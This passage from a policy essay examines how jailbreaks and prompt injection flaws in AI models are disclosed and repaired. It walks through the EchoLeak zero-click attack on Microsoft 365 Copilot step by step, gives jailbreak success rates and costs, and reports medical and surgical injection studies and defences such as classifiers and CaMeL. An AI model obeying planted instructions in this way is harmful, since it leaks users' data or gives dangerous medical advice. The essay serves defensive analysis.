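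CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports of flaws, coordinate across agencies and authorise publication. Officials could handle classified details about weapons, which an independent body might struggle to do. But researchers in other countries may hesitate to send working attacks to a US intelligence agency, and a government in a dispute with a developer would control what the public learned about flaws in the developer's systems. An independent clearinghouse would have a different weakness, because it would depend on money from the companies it graded.

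Either version would hold a valuable collection of working attacks. It could reduce the danger by deleting full prompts once developers had reproduced them.

### What the June 2026 order set up

In 2026 the US government created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June, required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, together with the NSA and CISA. The order covers AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws in other software and doesn't mention jailbreaks.

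The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, began work in July. The White House (2026) announced that it was already taking in vulnerabilities from several industries. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, and the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

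A prompt injection in a product such as Cursor might count as a software vulnerability and qualify for Gold Eagle, but a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain a poison almost certainly would not. Gold Eagle could add jailbreaks to its remit, though its staff would need different skills. *Policy Pulse* also points out that the order sets no disclosure standard even for the software flaws that AI models find.

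The order also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. In Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun compares this to telling vendors about flaws before release, but objects that the disclosure "isn't directly actionable". A vulnerability report gives the vendor a particular flaw to repair, whereas officials with early access to a model would first have to find its flaws themselves.

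### Legal protection for researchers

Anyone who tests a chatbot for jailbreaks will probably break its terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue them. Many software vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others.

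Even a safe harbour may not protect researchers who report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it may cover only what is in a programme's scope, and most programmes exclude jailbreaks. HackerOne has published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies could adopt for jailbreaks even if they don't pay for reports of them.

A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors or other companies. This matters especially for prompt injection, because a test may involve several parties' systems. The June order directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It is aimed at criminals but contains no exception for researchers. US copyright law has a temporary exemption for security research that involves breaking digital locks, and the Copyright Office is reviewing whether it should continue from 2027 to 2030.

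Britain has been considering a defence for researchers under its Computer Misuse Act. According to *Policy Pulse*, the proposed defence would cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. Campaigners want the defence to depend on what the researcher did and intended, and on whether the benefit outweighed the harm. That test suits jailbreaks better, because many people who find them have no security qualification.

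No safe harbour can remove the legal risk of some reports. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher whose prompt produces it may break the law by keeping the evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems include a warning about this. FLARE-AI does not accept reports involving this material and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

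### Publishing early or keeping the secret

The report that led to the Fable 5 suspension shows how secrecy can prevent outsiders from judging between conflicting accounts of a flaw. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, while Anthropic described it as narrow and said the evidence was only verbal. Anthropic later showed a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had complied when asked to fix it. She considered this "the model working as intended".

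Anthropic chose her as a reader but did not pay her, and other experts may have disagreed with her. Publishing a careful summary would have let them say so, and it would probably have helped attackers little, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Requiring secrecy can also spread the jailbreaks it is meant to contain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who dislike the terms will publish their jailbreaks on social media or sell them. When OpenAI launched a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that the bounty's NDA would silence them and that they would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a report.

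Immediate publication is worse for serious jailbreaks because it gives attackers a working attack. Even a general description can help them. The UK's AI Security Institute published its stronger attack method in February 2026, and CNAS thinks the technique made jailbreaks easier to find. Developers could also study it, so the net effect is hard to estimate.

Early warning is easier to justify for prompt injection, because users can disconnect the agent at once. A warning can name the product and the risky connection without reproducing the hidden text.

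Facts about a jailbreak could become public in stages. A developer could quickly disclose that a serious jailbreak exists, which models it affects and when the report arrived. The general method could follow after the repair, and the exact prompt might stay secret for as long as it works on any widely used model. If the embargo ended without a repair, the clearinghouse would publish the fact that the developer had not repaired the jailbreak, but not the prompt. Attackers would then learn which product to try, but they can already learn that from FAR.AI's public leaderboard.

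## Repairing a jailbreak

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can't fix the problem by rewriting faulty lines of code, as programmers usually can with an ordinary software bug, because a model's refusals are only probable and depend on all of its weights at once. The developer has to change something broader: the classifiers around the model, the model itself, the rules about who may use it, or how staff look for misuse afterwards.

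### Retraining a classifier

A classifier is smaller than the model it guards, and retraining it leaves the model alone, so it is often the easiest thing to repair. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. In an example from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a category that includes nerve agents. A repair goes roughly like this:

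1. The developer checks whether the jailbreak exposed a gap in the rules, and rewrites them if it did.
2. A language model generates many harmful and harmless conversations from the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, presents this as a way to update safeguards as new threats appear.
3. The developer adds the reported jailbreak and variants of it. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company altered its examples to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then kept adding attacks from its own automated attackers.
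4. The developer retrains the classifier and tests it on both attacks and ordinary traffic.

A classifier trained only on the reported wording of a jailbreak may miss a paraphrase, so the training data also includes variants. It includes harmless conversations to keep the classifier from blocking everything that resembles the attack.

This work takes weeks. Anthropic took less than three weeks to produce the classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension, and "several weeks" for a later revision of its biology classifier.

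The first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer, and the current one adds about 1% because it splits the work into two stages. As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A "probe" multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the conversation, and the system blocks the answer if a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that, in a test on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

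Sometimes new examples are not enough to repair a jailbreak. US and British government testers found several flaws in Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar change to a system that judged requests and answers separately, which attackers exploited. A classifier that read both together cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing until the two-stage design reduced the amount required. A legal duty that counted only quick patches as repairs would discourage such redesigns.

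### Changing the model, the access or the monitoring

The developer can also retrain the model, adding the jailbreak and its variants to the examples that teach it to refuse. Retraining changes the model's weights, so every product built on it then runs on a slightly different model, and the developer has to repeat its other tests. A developer that uses a probe would probably have to refit it too, since a probe is fitted to the activations of one particular model.

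Developers therefore tend to leave such changes for the next release and use something quicker in the meantime. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic noticed that the underlying model gave overly specific advice about taking illegal drugs. It added an instruction to the system prompt of its chat website and left the retraining for future models. A developer can change a system prompt almost immediately because it is only text. The prompt can also make a large difference to how safely a model handles plainly harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the model handled 94.7% of them safely without a system prompt and 99.5% with the website's prompt. But companies that build their own products on the model don't automatically get that prompt, and a jailbreak may cause the model to ignore it.

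A developer can also leave the jailbreak unrepaired and restrict who can use the abilities it unlocks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, and Anthropic expects to keep the block until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. A developer can apply such a limit overnight if it already has a system for checking identities. Honest users who can't prove their credentials, such as students and hobbyists, lose access along with the attackers.

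Monitoring doesn't change the model. Staff or software search stored conversations for misuse, and the developer bans the accounts responsible. A ban takes effect immediately, but by then the model has already given some harmful answers, and the banned person may open another account. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi notes that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Monitoring should work better against people who are still searching for a jailbreak than against people who copy a finished one, because searching may take thousands of failed attempts and copying may take only one.

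### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Suppose that a million requests include 100 attacks. With a high threshold, the classifier might block 90 of the attacks and 500 harmless requests. With a lower one, it might block 98 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests. The developer has stopped eight more attacks by obstructing 9,500 more honest requests. (These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because attacks are rare.)

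Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The margin catches attacks that look almost innocent. It also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier unlocks only requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic classifies all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind, though it was judging its own product.

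The company gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions ran without interruption, so a classifier stepped in during fewer than one in twenty. The user then usually got an answer from Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which made a false positive less disruptive than an outright refusal. In biology the margin covered nearly everything, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results.

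A developer can narrow the margin later, as it learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its biology rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and cut interruptions by about 85%, though professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, yet was about equally hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break. With a given classifier, more security means less convenience, but a better classifier can improve both. For urgent repairs, it therefore seems sensible to widen the margin first, then spend some weeks making it more precise.

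Developers can also decide to allow behavior they used to block. The jailbreak that led to the June order got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software. By September, Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, because this helps defenders more than attackers. Much of what the government had treated as a dangerous bypass was now an ordinary feature. A duty to repair jailbreaks would need a way to distinguish fixing a flaw from deciding it isn't a flaw. Anthropic's change seems reasonable.

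### The January 2026 result

The best-known evidence that repairs can hold comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. They paid outsiders to attack a series of classifier systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and as a serious break if it got more than five such answers.

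| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Four of the breaks in the oldest system were universal, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious break and no universal jailbreak.

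The trend is encouraging, but the last row is weaker evidence of better security than it appears. If the newest system had been exactly as breakable as the one before it, and every attempt had the same small chance of success, 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one serious break about 48% of the time. Even the oldest system would have done that well about 12% of the time. The drop in computing requirements is much more certain than the last gain in security.

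Test results also depend on the attackers' skill. The main test of the third system found no universal jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A result of zero therefore reflects the testers' skill as much as the strength of the safeguards, and the same caution applies to every test that follows.

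### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak within six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

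The results for Fable 5 seem to contradict each other. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Yet in findings that Anthropic published at launch, AISI reported that it had found a jailbreak within a few hours. This jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI had extended it to agentic tasks and sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

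Both statements are accurate, because Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Its test tasks include writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, which may take many steps. AISI's jailbreak covered a range of subjects but did not last through such tasks. In CNAS's proposed terms, it had considerable universality and little depth. It might well have counted as universal if answers to single questions were enough.

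The better definition depends on the attacker. An experienced hacker can do a lot with good answers to single questions, while a beginner needs the model to do the whole job. AISI described its results as interim and was still improving the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. It warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks, so "a few hours" for Fable 5 and "six hours" for GPT-5.5 do not show which was harder to break.

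Other testers had less success with Fable 5's safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts on a slightly different model with nearly the same safeguards, and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Unlike real criminals, they could not automate their attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could retry after every block, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

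### Newer models and other testers

Anthropic reports no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours testing the model and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained working attack code in four sessions, but only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Repairing Fable 5.1 alone would not fully prevent this. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that got useful information for two of 200 harmful or ambiguous queries.

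These testers worked with Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not examine the 5.1 models before release. AISI had done best against Fable 5, so its absence makes the newer results less convincing.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue for as long as the model was in use. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. Automated searches let a developer find some flaws before an outsider does, and they supply variants for the next round of training.

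Franco (2026), who heads an AI security laboratory in Italy, reported less favourable findings. He ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had three other models check every apparent success. He concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

The breadth of his categories may explain part of the disagreement. Developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking a model on an ordinary subject therefore shows little about its protection against weapons requests.

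Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives a rare count of how many old jailbreaks work on new models. His organisation, 0DIN, tested its collection of known techniques and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Each new model seems to have blocked many old techniques. The suspension cut the test of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum. The counts also don't distinguish trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals may not get past the separate classifiers, as Anthropic argued when a jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5.

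### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures a model's security by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a tool that recombined them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and calculated the cost for an attacker with the same tool.

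*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the lowest price of a jailbreak at $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. For $58, an attacker could get harmful information from Grok in every field tested. The researchers did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way would cost more than $14,000, nearly 600 times the lowest price.

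The prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. The $14,000 figure is much less certain than the $24 figure because it is an estimate for something nobody found. That price might deter a curious teenager or a petty criminal, but it would hardly deter a government or a well-funded gang.

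Only the first attacker has to do the work of finding a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes it, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. Good safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find, and quick repairs shorten the time a published one works. A developer with strong safeguards and slow repairs could still leave the public exposed for weeks after a single leak.

### What Vassilev's proof leaves open

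The theoretical argument that repair never ends rests on Vassilev's proof that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that will defeat it. Each set has its own weak spot, so the proof does not mean that one prompt defeats every model. If the developer adds a guardrail to cover the weak spot, the result is a new finite set with another weak spot. Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows the same pattern, in that a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and adding that statement as a new axiom leaves another.

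The proof establishes that such a prompt exists, but not whether an attacker would need ten minutes or a thousand years to find one. Combination locks can always be opened by trying every combination, but people still use them because that takes too long. Only tests like those of AISI and FAR.AI can indicate how long finding a successful prompt is likely to take.

Other controls don't depend on judging prompts. A developer can ban an account or require identification whatever the user types, and a deployer can limit what an agent can access. Attackers can get around some of these controls, for instance with a stolen identity, but they need something other than a clever prompt.

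A system that blocked every request would be impossible to jailbreak but also useless. The proof can therefore matter only for models that answer some requests. A wider safety margin makes a model slightly less useful, so developers can't simply widen it after every report.

### Endless repair or a higher price

The record so far supports both halves of this argument. Repair has no end in sight, but breaking a model has become much harder. Davies said that AISI had broken every model it had tried to test, and that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. His team took about ten minutes to break one model with a public attack, but more than seven hours to break another released six months later. He attributed the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by developers, since greater capability alone made models only slightly more robust.

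Fable 5 gives more direct evidence of how a change in safeguards affects attackers. The change slowed skilled testers but did not eliminate the flaw. Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Trajectory Labs testers needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, and the adapted jailbreak unlocked only one of the harder tasks. They spent roughly five more days trying to apply the stronger attack method that AISI had published in February, and found no universal jailbreak.

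The price argument seems stronger for hosted models and for the few subjects that developers defend seriously. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. It also depends on other developers, since raising the price of jailbreaking one model to $14,000 achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another for $24. FAR.AI found that the models that are cheap to jailbreak lack defences already in use elsewhere, which suggests that the largest gains would come from the developers who have done least.

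There are no public figures on how many real attacks have been prevented by making jailbreaks take more time and money. Testers measure hours and dollars because those are easy to observe, while an attacker who gives up leaves no record. But such figures are also missing for most locks and for pacemaker security patches, and the FDA asks device makers for an acceptable residual risk, not for proof that a patch stopped an attack.

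A similar duty for AI could require a developer to block the reported jailbreak and its obvious variants, retest with attackers who know about the repair, and publish how the repair affects false positives. Regulators would have to revise the standard often, because a safeguard that costs $14,000 to break today may cost much less once somebody builds a better tool.

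## Repairing a prompt injection flaw

An instruction planted in an email causes harm only if the text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the system around the model does something harmful as a result. Engineers can interrupt the attack at any of these points, so they have more options than with a jailbreak, which only needs the model to answer. The model's tendency to follow the text is the hardest part to repair because it comes from the way language models work.

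### Why no programming rule closes it

In SQL injection, a database runs a visitor's words as commands. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. They send the database a fixed command with a placeholder, and send the visitor's words separately to fill it. David C points out that this works whatever the visitor types.

Websites were slow to adopt even this complete fix. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and by his account it peaked around 2010, after many websites had launched without protection. It took a decade of break-ins before defaults became safer.

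A language model has no separate place for data. A developer can put labels around an email to mark it as material to read only, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and they only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

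### EchoLeak: one exit closed

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how it worked. In general terms:

1. The email sits in the employee's mailbox. She need not open it.
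2. She later asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches her mail and files for relevant text and picks up the email along with confidential documents.
3. The model follows the planted instruction and puts confidential data into its answer, in a form that makes her software contact the attacker's server.
4. That contact delivers the data, without a click from her.

Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, but the attack got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a list limited which sites the page could contact.

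Microsoft and Aim then handled EchoLeak much like any other software vulnerability. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported it privately in January, Microsoft began repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, and both published in June. The flaw got a CVE number. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no real attacks. The only disagreement was over severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). A law with a shorter deadline for critical flaws would have to specify which score to use.

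Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from outside content and has added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for attackers to extract data, but the model can still mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction, and attackers can look for other ways to get the data out.

Researchers have kept finding ways to get data out of Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft had already worked from February to July 2024 on a similar flaw, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), in which the victim had to click a link. In June 2026, Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reported another one-click attack, which combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a further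 leak in August. On 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three new attacks that needed no click. Microsoft had fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and again nobody knew of any victims.

The ReLeak researchers belong to the team that found EchoLeak, which is now part of the security company Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their verdict that "too little progress has been made". They sell protection against such attacks, but the dates support their verdict. Copilot has had at least seven repairs since 2024, and each closed a real hole. But a stranger's text can still steer Copilot, and that weakness has probably been open all along. A duty to "repair the flaw" could mean closing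 each hole as it is found, which Microsoft can do, or preventing a stranger's text from steering Copilot at all, which it cannot.

### How often models obey in medical tests

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) used 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models to measure how readily the models follow planted text. The researchers simulated the injections with a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the scenarios with extremely high potential for harm, which included drugs such as thalidomide that are dangerous in pregnancy.

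Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested models that interpret video. They showed four models 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies and set them eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. They then planted misleading text, either in the prompt or in the picture itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

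| Model | No attack | Text in the prompt | Text in the picture for the whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 24 |

Text that appeared only briefly did less damage, at least to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than 70% right. A caption falsely denying bleeding could make models miss it, and one falsely claiming bleeding made Qwen report it in nearly every clip that had none.

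These results come from laboratory tests on older models, with no patients. The surgical attack also assumes the attacker has already broken into the connection between the camera and the model. Someone with that access could alter the picture and mislead the surgeon without any AI. A hospital could therefore prevent much of this danger with ordinary network security.

### Training, labels and filters

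The developer can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions over anything in the material it reads. The surgical study roughly indicates how much a better model helps. Planted text in the prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 48 percentage points and its successor's by 35. Google changed much else between the two versions, so training against injections may explain little of the difference. A model that is right 45% of the time is still useless in an operating theatre. Training can also go too far, making an agent ignore instructions that its user wants it to follow, such as the setup steps in a manual.

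The company that builds a product on the model can easily label outside text as data or repeat the user's request after it. It can also ask the model to reason step by step, but the effect can vary between models. When Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict, Qwen's accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67%, while GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. A company that changes the model inside its product may therefore turn a working defence into a harmful one, and would need to test the defence again.

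Filters are meant to catch the planted text before the model reads it. A company can retrain them on new attacks, as developers do with jailbreak classifiers, but email is hard to filter. Legitimate messages are full of instructions ("please send me the final figures by Friday"), and the EchoLeak email looked like one of them because its wording addressed the employee. A filter strict enough to stop every such email would also stop much of a company's correspondence. Ravia adds that good training examples are scarce, since an injection can have any subject, tone or language. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase the attack.

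He also recommends logging what the model reads and does. Attackers will probably need several attempts, and failed ones leave traces such as rejected commands. However, a patient attacker could practise on his own account, where only the company that runs the service, not the victim's security staff, could notice.

### Asking the user

An agent can ask for approval before it does anything risky, as ChatGPT does when it detects that it is about to pass information to a third party. This helps only if the user leaves it on. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension trigger built-in tasks and read the user's email. Manifold Security, the company that found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking". The flaw was more an ordinary programming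 error than an injection, since the assistant did not check that a click came from a person. A confirmation button with the same error would give no protection, because another extension could click it.

Approval takes time, and an agent that needs it can't finish a long task while its user sleeps. People who have approved fifty harmless emails may not read the next one closely. Designers can also require approval only for actions they know can send data out. In EchoLeak, the data left while the employee's software was displaying an answer, when nobody would have thought to ask her permission.

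### Taking permissions away

Narrowing an agent's permissions limits what an attacker can gain, though the model remains as easy to fool. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to material from untrusted sources, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Meta's popular "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these three properties unless a person approves its actions.

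An assistant that answers email has all three, and each way of following the rule makes it less useful. If it reads only messages from colleagues, it can't deal with customers. If it can't send anything, the user has to send every reply herself. If it sees no private data, its replies won't contain much. The loss depends on the job, so a single figure for lost tasks would be misleading.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, of Cohen and Fogel, called such rules helpful but incomplete. Researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. A list of approved commands can even help an attacker if it includes the commands he needs. EchoLeak shows that a rating based on official permissions can also understate the danger. Copilot could not send email on its own, so such a rating would have been near the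 mild end, but the designers had overlooked a less obvious way to send data out, and Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3.

*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* recommends that clinical assistants search only the current patient's records. It notes that leaks often come from badly configured access controls and that it is too late to filter the answer once confidential data has entered the prompt.

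A chatbot in Utah shows what permission limits can achieve. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tested a chatbot from Doctronic, a startup whose AI renews prescriptions under a state pilot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the testers got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and spread conspiracy theories about vaccines. They had shown it a forged regulatory bulletin, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). This was a jailbreak because the testers were the users, but a forged document from a third party could work similarly. Mindgard said in March that the flaws remained.

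Doctronic replied that the testers had used its public chatbot and that the unsafe text "doesn’t authorize a prescription" (MedCity News, 2026). The Utah pilot does not let the bot write new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs such as OxyContin. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and doctors review the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). If those limits hold, the tripled dose would not have become a prescription. They would not help a patient who followed bad advice from the public chatbot, and they do not excuse leaving a reported flaw open for two months. Still, Utah's rules on what the bot may do seem to have protected patients better than the bot's training did.

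### Deciding before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, comes closest to a parameterised query for language models. It keeps untrusted text from choosing what an agent does. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the minutes of yesterday's meeting to Bob:

1. A first model sees only her request and writes a plan: find the minutes, look up Bob's address, send the minutes there.
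2. A second model reads the documents and extracts what the plan calls for. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of information came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action.

If the minutes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger, the first model never receives it. The instruction may cause the second model to supply the stranger's address, but the program records that the address came from the minutes and not from the user's contacts. A rule can then forbid sending anything there, even if neither model detects the attack.

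*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office tasks while reading planted instructions. It also reports that CaMeL completes about as many tasks as other systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) found CaMeL much more secure than labelling outside text, repeating the user's request or limiting the agent to a few tools, but with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness.

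The design does nothing about false statements, so minutes that misreport a decision will still mislead the user. It also works best for tasks that someone can plan in advance. Many people want agents for tasks like "Deal with whatever people have asked for in my inbox", which is hard to plan without reading the inbox, and reading it first would let strangers influence the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also found a gap when several agents work together. In its example, one agent reads a database that contains a planted instruction and passes the result to a coordinating agent. CaMeL correctly treats the text as untrusted in both. But when the coordinator hands the text to a third agent, which sends email, the untrusted label is lost and the text arrives as that agent's user request. The third agent therefore trusts it and can leak private data. A company that connects several protected agents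 can thus end up with an unprotected system.

### Who can apply which remedy

The word "deployer" can hide two different companies. Microsoft builds Copilot on a model, and a bank that buys Copilot decides who in the bank may use it. Here the first is the application vendor and the second is the deployer. They can do different things about an injection:

| Remedy | Model developer | Application vendor | Deployer |
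|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrains the model | Can choose a more resistant model | Little |
| Labels and filters | Can supply a filter | Builds them into the product | Can sometimes add its own filter |
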